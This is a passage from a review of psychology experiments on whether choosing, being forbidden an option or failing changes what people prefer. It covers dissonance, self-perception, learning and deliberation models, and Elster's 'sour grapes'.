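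The lotteries were also better defined than the options in other experiments. Someone who has chosen Greece over Thailand can start to think about beaches instead of air fares, and her rating will change. She can do little to reinterpret a 32 per cent chance of £4.70. On this view, choosing changes preferences when people are unsure what an option is worth to them, as they are with most holidays and jobs but less so with small sums of money.

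The most important difference is that the first eight choices involved no trade-off. A person who turns down a 27 per cent chance of £4.70 for a 32 per cent chance of the same prize gives up nothing. In Festinger's formula, D is zero and so is the dissonance. His theory therefore predicts Alós-Ferrer and Granic's result. Self-perception theory does not clearly predict a different one, because people who took the better odds would have no reason to conclude that they especially liked that lottery.

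The experiment is evidence against the broad claim that any act of choosing makes people like what they chose. As Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge, it does not test the narrower claim that hard choices do so. They also checked whether earlier choices mattered more when the later decision was close, because a small change in liking would be most likely to change the outcome there. The estimate was 2.7 percentage points in the expected direction, with a standard error of the same size, which is compatible with no effect or a modest one.

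Their method would be hard to extend to choices where people regret giving up the other option. To decide in advance what people will choose, without lying to them, a researcher has to make one option clearly better, and then nobody regrets giving up the other. If the options are close enough to cause regret, people will follow their own tastes, and their choices will again reveal what they already liked. Researchers can still study hard choices for real money by having each person choose between some pairs before the second valuation and other pairs after it, as Voigt and colleagues did with snacks, but they would need far more than 35 bidders to detect a small effect reliably.

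## Models and measurements of how choosing changes valuation

The experiments that control for the revealed-preference artifact suggest that choosing usually changes preferences a little, but most of them cannot show how. Festinger proposed that discomfort after the choice causes the change. Later researchers proposed that people infer their tastes from their own choices, that each choice trains their tastes, or that people revise their opinions of the options while they are still deciding. All of these processes would increase the spread between ratings of the chosen and rejected options, so researchers have needed other evidence to tell them apart.

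### Discomfort after the choice

If discomfort makes people change their attitudes, they should change less when they blame the discomfort on something else. Zanna and Cooper (1974) tested this in *Dissonance and the pill* with 77 male first-year students who had just taken a pill for what they thought was a separate experiment. The pill was a placebo, but the researchers led one group to expect tension, another relaxation, and a third no side effects. The students then wrote essays against their own opinions, with either high or low perceived choice.

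Among students who expected no side effects, those with high choice moved further towards the position in their essays. This difference almost disappeared among students who expected to feel tense, presumably because they attributed their tension to the pill. The difference grew among those who expected to feel relaxed, who may have reasoned that anything that made them tense despite the pill must be bothering them a lot.

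Croyle and Cooper (1983), in *Dissonance Arousal*, describe a 1978 experiment in which Cooper, Zanna and a colleague gave students an amphetamine, a sedative or a placebo, and told them all that it was a placebo. Among students who had high choice about writing an essay, the amphetamine increased attitude change, and the sedative reduced it to the level of students who took a placebo and had little choice. Students who took the amphetamine changed their attitudes even with little choice, as if they had mistaken the drug's effects for discomfort about the essay.

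Croyle and Cooper then tried to measure the arousal directly. They repeated their essay experiment on a campus alcohol ban with 30 new students, recording heart rate and the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises in short bursts when people are under emotional stress. In the three minutes after writing, students who had freely argued for the ban averaged 8.1 bursts. Those told to argue for it averaged 5.5, and those who freely argued against it, which was their own view, averaged 4.6. Heart rates did not differ between the groups.

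In Croyle and Cooper's earlier experiment without the recording equipment, students who freely argued for the ban changed their attitudes a great deal. This time attitudes changed by an average of only 0.2 points on a 31-point scale. Croyle and Cooper suggested that the students blamed their tension on the equipment, which the experimenter had tried to reassure them about. This may be right, but it means that dissonance theory could have accommodated either result. The large change in the first experiment, which was small, may also have been partly due to chance.

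Croyle and Cooper summarise an earlier free-choice study with a similar gap. In 1967 Harold Gerard recorded people's pulses as they chose between paintings. Those choosing between their third- and fourth-ranked paintings showed more signs of stress than those choosing between their third and eighth, but their rankings did not spread significantly. Gerard also excluded seven people who chose the lower-ranked painting, six of them from the group with the harder choice.

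Arousal also differs from discomfort, since people can be excited without being unhappy. Losch and Cacioppo (1990), in *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus*, concluded that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of dissonance, not the bodily arousal that comes with it.

The pill experiment remains the best evidence that discomfort drives attitude change, because a belief about a pill's side effects gives someone no reason to think differently about the topic of an essay. But this interpretation depends on high choice producing more attitude change than low choice. The 2024 replication found no such difference among 3,822 students, whereas Zanna and Cooper had about 13 students in each of their six groups. If perceived choice has little or no effect on attitudes, there was little or no effect for the pill to remove.

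### Inferring a preference from a choice

In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often learn what they like the same way they learn what others like, by observing behavior. Someone who sees a colleague choose a toaster over a lamp concludes that he prefers the toaster. According to Bem's self-perception theory, the colleague may draw the same conclusion about himself, particularly if he had no strong opinion beforehand, and he need not feel uncomfortable to do so.

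Bem supported this idea by describing a participant in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment to other students and asking them to guess how much he had enjoyed the tasks. They guessed that a man paid $1 to praise the tasks had liked them more than a man paid $20, although the students themselves had told no lie to feel uneasy about.

In their critique, Chen and Risen pointed out that a choice is evidence of what someone already liked. Bem's self-perception theory implies that the chooser uses this evidence too. If so, it is partly a matter of definition whether the chooser's preference has changed or he has only become surer of it.

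Dissonance and self-perception theories proved hard to separate because both predict that attitudes will move towards behaviour, and both are flexible. In the early 1970s, for example, some experimenters reminded people of their original attitudes. A reminder should weaken self-perception, since people who know what they think have less need to infer it. But dissonance theorists could explain either an increase in attitude change, because the reminder made the conflict more obvious, or a decrease, because it made the old attitude harder to abandon.

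The pill experiment was a better test, because self-perception theory gives no obvious reason why expecting to feel tense should matter. In *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977), Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper argued that self-perception explains attitude change when people act in line with their attitudes, and dissonance explains it when they act against them. Self-perception would then be the more natural explanation for many free-choice experiments, because people take home something they already like, although they also give up something they like.

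More recent evidence also favours inference. *Decision-Induced Preference Modulation*, a seminar abstract from ERIM, a research institute at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, summarises thirteen preregistered experiments, with 6,248 people in the seven main ones. Researchers asked some people which of two attractive options they would choose and others which they would reject. Preferences moved further apart after rejecting than after choosing. The difference depended on how much people thought their decision revealed about their tastes, while measures of dissonance did not help explain it. Asking people to reject an option may also change how carefully they decide, and so the size of the artifact, but the researchers used several methods to deal with this.

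### Choices that people forget

Both theories seem to require that people remember what they did, since nobody can feel uneasy about a forgotten choice or draw conclusions from it. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues tested this in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (2001) with 12 people who had lost most of their ability to form new conscious memories and 12 others of similar age and education.

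Each person ranked fifteen small art prints and then chose which of two pairs they would rather hang at home. One pair was the prints they had ranked fourth and tenth, and the other was the prints they had ranked sixth and twelfth. After naming foreign cities for a while, they ranked the prints again. At the end, the researchers asked them which four prints had been in the choice and whether they had chosen or rejected each one.

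| | People with amnesia | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 2.33 | 1.98 |
| Spread for similar prints with no choice | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Prints from the choice correctly identified (27% by chance) | 25% | 33% |
| Identified prints correctly sorted into chosen and rejected (50% by chance) | 44% | 91% |

The people with amnesia could not say what they had chosen, yet their rankings of the chosen and rejected prints moved apart as much as everyone else's. In a second experiment, 32 Harvard students chose and reranked prints, half of them while counting tones. Counting impaired their memory of which prints had been in the choice, but the spread was almost the same with counting (1.35) as without (1.32). Lieberman and colleagues concluded that choosing can change attitudes with little conscious thought.

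The study had no rate-rate-choose control, so its spread may reflect tastes that never changed. The prints that people did not choose between cannot show how large this artifact was. If someone chose the fourth and tenth prints from one set, the researchers treated the fourth and tenth prints in the other set as if the person had chosen them too. This measures ordinary changes in ranking but not the artifact, because the person made no actual choice among those prints.

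Conditions favored the artifact because the choice was close. The two pairs had average ranks of 7 and 9, and about a third of participants picked the pair they had ranked lower. Chen and Risen's control groups, who faced a similarly close choice, showed spreads of 1.75 and 0.94. The comparison is rough because Lieberman and colleagues averaged over pairs of prints. Still, the artifact does not depend on memory and could account for much of what they found in both groups.

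Even if the change was real, Lieberman and colleagues acknowledge that it might have happened while people were looking at the prints and still knew what they were choosing. In that case, the study could rule out discomfort or reflection that comes much later, but not a quick change at the time.

Later studies suggest otherwise. *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat and colleagues, 2017) linked preference change to memory for past choices, as Salti and colleagues had done earlier. The Institut du Cerveau in Paris, where Chammat worked, says the study showed that past choices alter preferences only when people remember them. The link does not prove that memory causes preference change, because people may remember best the choices they cared about most. But it leaves little reason to rely on the 2001 result.

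### Learning from each choice

Neither dissonance theory nor self-perception theory predicts exactly how much a preference should change. Hornsby and Love (2020) offer a mathematical model that does, in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*. They assume that people judge options by their attributes rather than storing a separate value for every product or politician. Each option is a point defined by its attributes, such as a beer's bitterness and label colour, and each person has an ideal point in the same space. People tend to choose the option closest to their ideal.

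Let o_ij be the value of attribute j for option i, p_j the person's ideal value for that attribute, and w_j the attention they pay to it. The distance between option i and the ideal, and the probability of choosing it, are:

d_i = √[ Σ_j w_j (o_ij − p_j)² ]

P_i = exp(−γ d_i) / Σ_k exp(−γ d_k)

The number γ sets how strongly distance affects the choice. After each choice, the model changes the ideal point and the attention weights so that the same choice would be more likely next time. With c_i equal to 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, Hornsby and Love's rules are equivalent to:

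change in p_j = η_p γ w_j Σ_i (c_i − P_i)(o_ij − p_j) / d_i

change in w_j = −½ η_w γ Σ_i (c_i − P_i)(o_ij − p_j)² / d_i

The learning rates η_p and η_w set the size of each step. The model's error, c_i − P_i, is the difference between the person's choice and the model's prediction. It moves the ideal towards the chosen option and away from the rejected one, and it is large when the choice was unexpected.

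Suppose two beers taste the same, scoring 0.2 for bitterness, but their label colours score 0.8 and 0.2. A drinker's ideal is 0.5 on both attributes, both attention weights are 0.5, γ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Both beers are 0.3 from her ideal, so she has a 50 per cent chance of choosing each. She happens to take the one with the 0.8 label. Her choice pulls her ideal towards the chosen beer and pushes it away from the rejected one. These two effects cancel out for bitterness but add up for label colour, where her ideal rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Next time, her chance of taking the same beer is about 51 per cent. If she keeps taking it, she starts to pay more attention to label colour and less to bitterness.

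Hornsby and Love simulated a drinker making 10,000 choices. The drinker began with no preference and ended with a strong one for whichever type it had happened to choose more often early on.

This model predicts that a choice will also change people's liking for other things that share features with what they chose. In Hornsby and Love's first experiment, about 1,000 people designed toy robots and then saw random patterns on the backs of their own robot and a rival robot made from the features they had turned down. They slightly preferred patterns found only on their own robot to patterns found on both, and they liked patterns found only on the rival least. But the rival was frowning, and the experimenters said it disliked the participant's design, so people might have disliked its pattern even if they had learned nothing from their choices.

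Their second experiment involved 953 Americans who voted for one of two fictional politicians on trivial grounds, such as whether he liked cats or dogs. The chosen politician then revealed a view on abortion, immigration or trade, and his rival revealed the opposite one. Participants rated their agreement with a slider, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 1 (left-wing) to 100 (right-wing).

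| Participants | Median if their candidate revealed a left-wing view | Median if he revealed a right-wing view | Chance that a random person in the second group scored higher than one in the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 56 | 56% |
| Democrats | 31.5 | 40 | 52% |
| Republicans | 49.5 | 82 | 63% |

The revealed-preference artifact cannot explain this result. The researchers assigned the candidates' views at random after the vote, so a participant's preference for cats could not have predicted which view they would hear. The effect was clear among Republicans but not statistically significant among Democrats (p = 0.054). Hornsby and Love had expected Republicans to shift more, but they based this on survey research into conservatives' values, not on the model.

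The experiment is weaker evidence for this learning process because dissonance could also explain the result. People who vote for a candidate and then learn that he holds an objectionable view may reduce their discomfort by deciding that the view is not so bad. The question also asked how much participants agreed with "your candidate", and some may have moved the slider out of loyalty or politeness. Since participants answered immediately, the experiment did not test whether any change in their views lasted until the next day.

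### Changing one's mind while deciding

Lee and Holyoak (2023) argue that much of the change happens before people announce a choice. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, they had 178 people rate 100 snacks from 1 to 100, choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, and rate the snacks again. One group chose by clicking on the snack they preferred. Another rated both snacks in a pair side by side, and the higher rating counted as their choice. A third gave these ratings and then clicked on a snack.

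At the time of the choice, the spread was 4.0 points among people who rated and clicked, and 6.5 points among people whose ratings served as the choice. By the final ratings, it was about 2 points in all three groups. Lee and Holyoak conclude that people exaggerate the difference between two options while deciding, which makes the decision easier, and that about half of the exaggeration fades afterwards. In support, they report that larger spreads went along with faster and more confident choices.

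Random error could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose someone likes two snacks equally and each rating has an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The snack that gets the higher rating during the choice counts as chosen, and it leads by about 11 points on average. Its average lead is zero in both the first and last ratings, so a spread of 11 points appears and then vanishes although the person's liking never changed. When people click on a snack after rating it, a passing mood can affect both the ratings and the click, with a similar result.

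Lee and Holyoak also found a correlation of about −0.5 between the change up to the choice and the change after it. If all three ratings contain independent errors of the same size, this correlation will be about −0.5 even if preferences stay constant, because an error that raises the middle rating increases the first change and reduces the second. The lasting spread of 2 points is therefore better evidence of a real change than the larger spread during the choice. Lee and Holyoak used simulations to argue that error alone could not explain their data, but acknowledged that participants may have decided privately and then set the sliders to match, and that some change may have happened after the choice.

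### Gathering evidence about what one likes

Many psychologists model decisions as a gradual gathering of evidence. While people look at two options, reasons for wanting each one come to mind, some of them misleading. They keep a running tally, and when one option is far enough ahead, they choose it. If the options are equally attractive, the tally wanders and the decision takes longer. In the simplest version, called the drift-diffusion model, each step works like this:

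new tally = old tally + rate × difference in liking + random error

Lee and Pezzulo investigated whether this process could produce spread. They give the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly, mainly because both taste good. When she has to choose between them, she can't decide based on taste, so she thinks about health and takes the orange. If health is still on her mind when she later rates the orange by itself, she will rate it higher than the chocolate. Her valuation changes before she chooses, and the change doesn't require any discomfort.

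Lee and Pezzulo simulated three versions of a model using the ratings and choices of 457 people who had rated snacks for overall appeal, pleasure and nutrition. The basic version used only overall appeal. The second kept separate tallies for pleasure and nutrition, and the third also allowed the two attributes to come to mind at different times. They calculated spread by comparing the difference in liking between the options before the choice with the difference implied by the final tally and the time taken to reach it.

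| | Spread after easy choices | Spread after hard choices | Greater spread when options had different strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.02 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Basic model | 0.04 | 0.31 | No |
| Separate attributes | −0.04 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Separate attributes with different start times | −0.01 | 0.23 | Yes |

The basic model produces spread because random errors can end a decision early. Suppose that each point of difference in liking adds an average of 1 to the tally per second, that the difference is 0.1, and that the person chooses when the tally reaches 1. Without error, this would take 10 seconds. If error brings the tally to 1 in 2 seconds, the inferred difference is 0.5, so the spread is 0.4. Errors matter less in easy choices, which end quickly.

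Only the versions with separate attributes reproduced the finding that people show more spread when one option is tastier and the other is healthier. This is some evidence that people reconsider what matters to them while deciding. But all three versions produced about three or four times as much spread as participants showed after hard choices. Lee and Pezzulo also had to assume that the final tally carries over to later ratings, because they had no model of how people rate snacks one at a time. They suggest that this process makes dissonance unnecessary to explain the spread, but the simulations show only that it could produce spread without dissonance.

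### A long series of snack choices

Deliberation may also affect later choices involving the same items. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people stated how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks and then made 210 choices between pairs. Each snack appeared seven times, and 60 of the pairs appeared twice. People were more likely to choose the same snack both times if the two choices were close together.

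Zylberberg and colleagues modeled how choosing changes valuation with a rule that adds a fixed amount to the value of the chosen snack after every choice and subtracts the same amount from the rejected one. The amount that best explained each person's choices averaged $0.18. The updated values predicted later choices better than the prices people had stated. They also predicted how long people took to decide, although the researchers had not used response times to set them.

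Such a rule could also work if preferences were constant but the stated prices were inaccurate, because each choice would help correct the error. To check this, the researchers applied the rule to the choices in reverse order, as in the time-reversal test of ratings described earlier. The rule worked better in the true order, so the values had changed during the session. The same was true in another snack experiment, but not in one where people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less.

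A change in valuation during the session does not show that choosing caused it. Someone who starts to crave salt will choose crisps several times in a row, and under the rule, each choice will appear to have raised their value. Zylberberg and colleagues built an evidence-gathering model in which the reasons that come to mind about a snack are similar to those that came to mind the last time it appeared. The model did not change a snack's value after a choice, yet it produced much the same pattern. They conclude that they cannot tell whether the change happens during deliberation or after it.

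Passing cravings are a less likely explanation for the results of experiments with a rate-rate-choose control. The control group chooses just after the second rating and long after the first, so drifting tastes should make its choices agree better with the second rating and produce at least as much spread as in the other group. But people who make their choice after the first rating and before the second usually show more spread.

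### When the change happens

| Account | When liking changes | Evidence that fits it | Evidence that fits it badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance reduction | After the choice, to relieve discomfort | Students who expected a pill to make them tense changed less | Perceived choice had no effect in the 2024 replication |
| Self-perception | After the choice, when people consider what they like | People changed more when they thought a decision revealed their tastes | The pill experiment |
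| Error-driven learning | After the choice, including liking for similar options | Voters moved towards views their candidate revealed later | The model did not predict the difference between Republicans and Democrats |
| Deliberation | Before or during the choice | Spread depends on the options' separate attributes | Blind choices also changed ratings |

Blind choices are the clearest evidence that some of the change comes after the choice. Sharot's participants could not have weighed up the two holiday destinations before pressing the button, yet their ratings of the "chosen" destinations rose. In the choice blindness experiment, people became more favourable to a face they had turned down, whereas deliberation before the choice would have made them like it less. But they may have found reasons to like the face while defending it aloud, which is a form of deliberation after the choice.

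Obvious choices, such as those in Alós-Ferrer and Granic's lottery experiment, cannot distinguish between the accounts. Dissonance and self-perception predict little or no change in preference after them. So does the deliberation account, because there is nothing to deliberate about. The learning model also predicts almost no change, because the choice is nearly certain and the model's error is therefore close to zero.

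## Experiments on options that are fixed, forbidden or out of reach

Most explanations of preference change start from something a person did, such as writing an essay or picking the orange. Elster's fox failed to get the grapes and had no say in the matter, so it is not obvious what he would need to justify. Since the 1960s, dissonance researchers have mostly held that people change their attitudes when they feel they could have refused. Yet Elster gave dissonance reduction as a mechanism behind sour grapes, where people have no choice.

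People may come to terms with whatever they cannot change, no matter who decided it, or they may justify their own decisions through one process and accept what others impose through another. Psychologists have studied this by making a choice final, forbidding an option or making it harder to get. When researchers decide at random who loses an option, the loss is unrelated to what people liked beforehand, so the revealed-preference artifact cannot arise.

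### The forbidden toy

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, studied 22 four-year-olds at the Harvard Preschool. An experimenter whom the children knew well showed each child five toys. He ranked the child's preferences by asking the child to choose between every pair. He then put the child's second favourite on a table, said he had to run an errand, and told the child to play with any toy except that one.

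In the mild version of the threat, the experimenter said he would be annoyed if the child played with the forbidden toy. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. He watched for ten minutes through a one-way mirror, and no child played with the forbidden toy. When he returned, he let the child play briefly with all five toys and then measured the child's ranking of them again. Every child went through both versions, about 45 days apart and in random order.

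Dissonance theory predicts more change after the mild threat, just as it predicted more change after the $1 payment. A child who expects only some annoyance has little reason to leave the toy alone, but can justify leaving it alone by deciding that it is not much fun.

| Situation | Children | Ranked the toy higher | Same | Ranked it lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a mild threat | 22 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
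| After a severe threat | 22 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| After the experimenter took the toy away | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 45 days after a mild threat | 11 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 45 days after a severe threat | 11 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

If we count each rise as +1 and each fall as −1, the effects of the two threats differ by a d of about 1.3 (p < 0.003). The artifact cannot explain this difference, because every child obeyed, so none were dropped for disobeying.

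Aronson and Carlsmith had not expected so many children to want the toy more after the severe threat. They suspected that the experimenter had drawn attention to it, or that the children had grown tired of the other four. To check, they brought back half the children a few weeks later. This time the experimenter made no threat and took the second-favourite toy with him when he left. The results closely matched those for the severe threat.

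When an adult carried a toy out of the room, putting it out of reach like the fox's grapes, none of the 11 children came to like it less. The children who did come to like a toy less could have picked it up and had decided not to. This suggests that choice matters, although the comparison is imperfect because the toy was always taken away in the last session, after the children had already been through the procedure twice.

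In 1965 Jonathan Freedman ran a version of the forbidden-toy experiment with older boys. Several weeks after the prohibition, another adult let the boys play with the toy. Those who had obeyed a mild threat were less likely to play with it than those who had obeyed a severe one. Other small studies followed, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at a scale close to that of the 2024 essay replication.

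### Choices that people cannot take back

Brehm tried to make his students' choices seem final. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested whether finality makes a difference. They offered Harvard students a free photography course, in which each student took twelve personally meaningful pictures and printed two. The experimenter then asked for one of the prints, supposedly for the course's files in England. She told some students she would keep it for a few days in case they wanted to swap, and told the others it was leaving immediately and they could not swap.

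The students had already rated how much they preferred one print to the other, and they rated this again about three days later. Preference for the print they had kept grew more among students who could not swap than among those who could. The difference was about d = 1.0 (p = 0.03), but with only 24 students, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.85. The difference was nearly as large more than a week after the decision, when nobody could swap any longer. Another group of students, who only predicted how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

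Gilbert and Ebert acknowledge that students who knew the decision was final may have made it more carefully. This could have introduced the artifact, because a more careful choice is better evidence of which print someone liked all along.

Their second experiment avoids this problem. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose between the ones they had ranked third and fourth. After they had chosen, the experimenter told them, at random, either that they could exchange the poster at any time in the next month or that they could not exchange it. About half of the students then predicted how they would rank the posters after writing about them for 15 minutes, and again they expected that being able to exchange the poster would make no difference. The other 29 wrote about the posters and then ranked them. The chosen poster rose by an average of 0.71 places among those who could not exchange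 it and fell by 0.07 places among those who could (d of about 0.8, p = 0.05). Any artifact should be the same in both groups, because they had chosen under the same conditions.

When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster study to 89 other students, two thirds said they would rather be in the group that could exchange their poster. People therefore seem to prefer an arrangement that leaves them less satisfied.

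Dissonance theory could explain either result. Someone who can still swap may not be stuck with her decision, so she has less to justify. But she also makes a new free choice each day that she does not swap, and free choice is supposed to increase dissonance. Gilbert and Ebert attribute the result to a "psychological immune system", a set of habits of thought that make outcomes look better and that people use mainly once they know an outcome is final.

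Neither experiment appears to have been directly replicated, but later work supports the general finding. The review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016) calls the evidence that people are less satisfied with reversible decisions unequivocal. *Reversible decisions* (2013), which reports three studies, finds that people who have made an irreversible decision more readily call to mind the good points of what they chose and the bad points of what they rejected. *Keeping one's options open* adds that a decision people can still reverse takes up working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind, and that this partly explains why they regret it more.

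### Outcomes that become more or less likely

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, studied how people respond to future events they do not control. In the week before the American presidential election of 2000, they gave a short survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping centre and Stanford University. Each survey contained one of five versions of an invented expert forecast, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore through a tie to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be on a scale from 1 to 9.

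Republicans liked the idea of a Bush presidency less when he was forecast to lose, and minded a Gore presidency less when Gore was forecast to win. Kay and colleagues call these reactions "sour grapes" and "sweet lemons". In both cases the correlation between the forecast and the rating was about 0.4, equivalent to a d of about 0.9. Democrats' ratings of Gore also followed the forecast, with a correlation of about 0.2, but their ratings of Bush did so only weakly (p = 0.07). People who supported neither party showed no clear trend. The researchers conclude that people adjust their wishes to their expectations only when the outcome matters to them.

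The forecasts could also have persuaded people, since it is some reason to think better of a candidate if most voters seem to favour him. Kay and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees estimated a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a rise or cut in tuition fees, which was either very large or small. Students thought less of a large cut when it was unlikely and minded a large rise less when it was likely. The odds made no difference to their views of small changes. The reported tests imply correlations of about 0.7 for large cuts and 0.5 for large rises.

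Those figures are surprisingly high for the effect of a single sentence. In a separate check with other students, the same sentence changed estimates of how likely the change was by less than two points on a nine-point scale. With about 17 students for each of the twelve versions, the experiment could easily have exaggerated the effect. There does not seem to be a direct replication, although Laurin later looked for similar changes in the three field studies of *Inaugurating Rationalization*. The artifact is not a concern in either experiment if the researchers handed out the versions at random, as their design requires, because nobody made a choice.

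### Restrictions that people accept or resist

Other experiments have found the opposite reaction. In 1966 Brehm proposed that people who lose a freedom, or might lose one, want to keep it or get it back, a motive he called reactance. That year he and several colleagues found that people rated a record as more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012) that people rationalize a restriction that is certain, complete and permanent but resist one that might not take effect. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explains that fighting a restriction nobody can change wastes effort, but when a restriction might be defeated, wanting the restricted thing more motivates people to fight.

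In one experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower city speed limits would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably (p = 0.04), and students told it was probable viewed them less favourably (p = 0.06). Each difference was a little over half a standard deviation and came mainly from students who drove often.

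Students might have reasoned that a law that is sure to pass must be a good one. So in the second experiment, Laurin and colleagues had 258 Americans read about a ban in either the United States or India on using a phone while driving. People then rated how important using a phone while driving was to them and how much being unable to do so would bother them. If they were only judging whether the ban was sensible, the country should not matter much.

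| What Americans read about a ban in their own country | Importance of phoning while driving, compared with people who read about no ban |
|---|---|
| It would definitely take effect | Lower, d about 0.5 |
| Officials were very likely to pass it | Higher, d about 0.4 |
| There was a reasonable chance that they would reject it | Higher, d about 0.6 |

The d values are estimates from the reported test statistics and the average group size. Readers of the Indian version showed no such pattern, and the overall difference between the countries was significant (p < 0.001). The individual comparisons in the table are less secure because Laurin and colleagues appear to have tested each pair of groups as if it were a comparison among all four. The ordinary test would give p values of about 0.06, 0.10 and 0.02.

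The Indian version does not rule out inference altogether, because Americans can learn more about what their neighbours think from an unopposed American law than from an Indian law. Some people may also have played down their phone use because it was about to become illegal. Random assignment rules out the artifact, but with only 25 to 32 people per group, an experiment has at best about an even chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.5. There seems to be no direct replication.

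The theory can explain several earlier results. The experimenter took the toy away for only ten minutes, and anyone who wanted Brehm's record could buy it in a shop, so neither restriction was permanent. But researchers can easily call a restriction incomplete or temporary after seeing that people resisted it.

The theory also does not fit well with the tuition experiment, in which students objected less to a large fee increase as its likelihood rose from 20 to 80 per cent. Laurin's drivers, by contrast, resisted a very likely ban about as much as a somewhat likely one. A fee increase may not provoke reactance, because it adds a cost without forbidding anything. Alternatively, the students may have resented any possible increase, but a little less as it became more likely. Kay and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no comparison group that read nothing about fees. An experiment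 could decide between these explanations by giving the same restriction odds of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent.

### Failure on a test

The fox could not reach the grapes because he could not jump high enough, whereas in most of these experiments an authority imposed the restrictions. According to Pedersen (2020), *Greener grass or sour grapes?* by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent reports six experiments on failure with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States, including two preregistered replications. In most of the six experiments, people took a practice round of a cognitive test and received a randomly assigned good or poor score.

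Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* describes how the researchers told people that they were in either the bottom or the top 20 per cent, then asked how they would feel about reaching the top 10 per cent on the real test. People with poor scores predicted that they would feel less happy, proud and grateful. They also said that the test had little to do with who they were or how they would do in life. Then everyone got a top score, and people who had done badly at first were just as happy as the others.

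The scores were random, so people's prior tastes could not explain the difference. The large total sample and the registered replications make this some of the strongest evidence that people play down a goal when it looks out of reach. However, the effect seems to depend on what the failure means to them. In *How Current Failures Affect Evaluations of Future Goals*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave 350 people two estimation tests, presented as a fun quiz, with tasks such as guessing the weight of a whale. Those who received one good and one poor score expected to be happier about later success on the test they had done badly on. In a second experiment with 407 people, however, those who saw the task as a measure of their ability devalued the goal after failing.

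### One process or two

Kay's voters, Laurin's drivers and Sjåstad's test-takers had chosen nothing, so people can play down what they cannot have without making a choice first. This may help explain why perceived choice made no difference in the 2024 replication. Whether an outcome is settled and matters to the person may be more important than who decided it.

The forbidden toy experiment is the main evidence that justifying one's own decisions is a separate process. The same children valued a toy less after holding back from it for little reason and more after an adult removed it. Experiments with holiday destinations and household goods also support this. People did not like a destination more after a computer picked it for them, or a household item more after Brehm gave it to them. The evidence fits two processes somewhat better than one, but it rests partly on 22 four-year-olds, and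 none of these experiments varied both who made the decision and whether it was final. A large experiment that varied both would be a stronger test.

### How well the experiments fit Elster's definition

The table compares each experiment with Elster's account of sour grapes, including his expectation that the old desire tends to return.

| Experiment | Was the option out of reach? | Did people want it less? | Did researchers measure desire once it was available again? |
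|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | No, the child could have disobeyed | Yes, 8 of 22 children | Yes |
| Toy taken away | Yes, for ten minutes | No, 7 of 11 wanted it more | Yes |
| Final choice of a print or poster | Yes, after people had rejected it | Yes, relative to what they kept | No |
| Unlikely election win or fee cut | Nearly | Yes, if it mattered to them | No |
| Certain ban on phoning while driving | Soon would be | Yes | No |
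| Poor practice score | Seemed to be | Yes, judging by predicted happiness | They measured happiness on succeeding |

Elster's definition also requires the process to be unintended, and in most cases it probably was. Gilbert and Ebert's forecasters did not expect finality to affect them, and people can hardly plan a change they do not foresee. Four-year-olds are also unlikely to deliberately reshape their characters in the way Elster associated with the Stoics. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictions when nobody drew attention to the restrictive part, or when they had few mental resources to spare. Deliberate self-discipline would presumably need attention and effort. But none of the researchers asked people whether they had been trying to change their minds.

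Only the experiments with toys directly measured whether the old desire came back. Aronson and Carlsmith had the children rank the toys again after returning the forbidden one, and some still liked it less. Of the 11 children who had heard the mild threat first, five still ranked the toy lower 45 days later. This is weak evidence of a lasting change, because children will often rank their second choice a place or two lower the next time anyway, and the difference from the severe threat was not significant. Freedman's boys also avoided a toy that they were now free to use. If these changes did last, they look more like a new preference, or a habit of obedience that outlasted the threat, than like sour grapes.

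Sjåstad's test-takers came closer to Elster's case, since people who had dismissed a top score were delighted to get one. But people can enjoy something without having wanted it. The fox might be pleased to be handed the grapes even if he would not have jumped for them again, and a surprise success may be especially pleasant after a failure. A closer test would be to tell people who had failed that the goal was now within reach, then measure how hard they worked for it before they received a new score.

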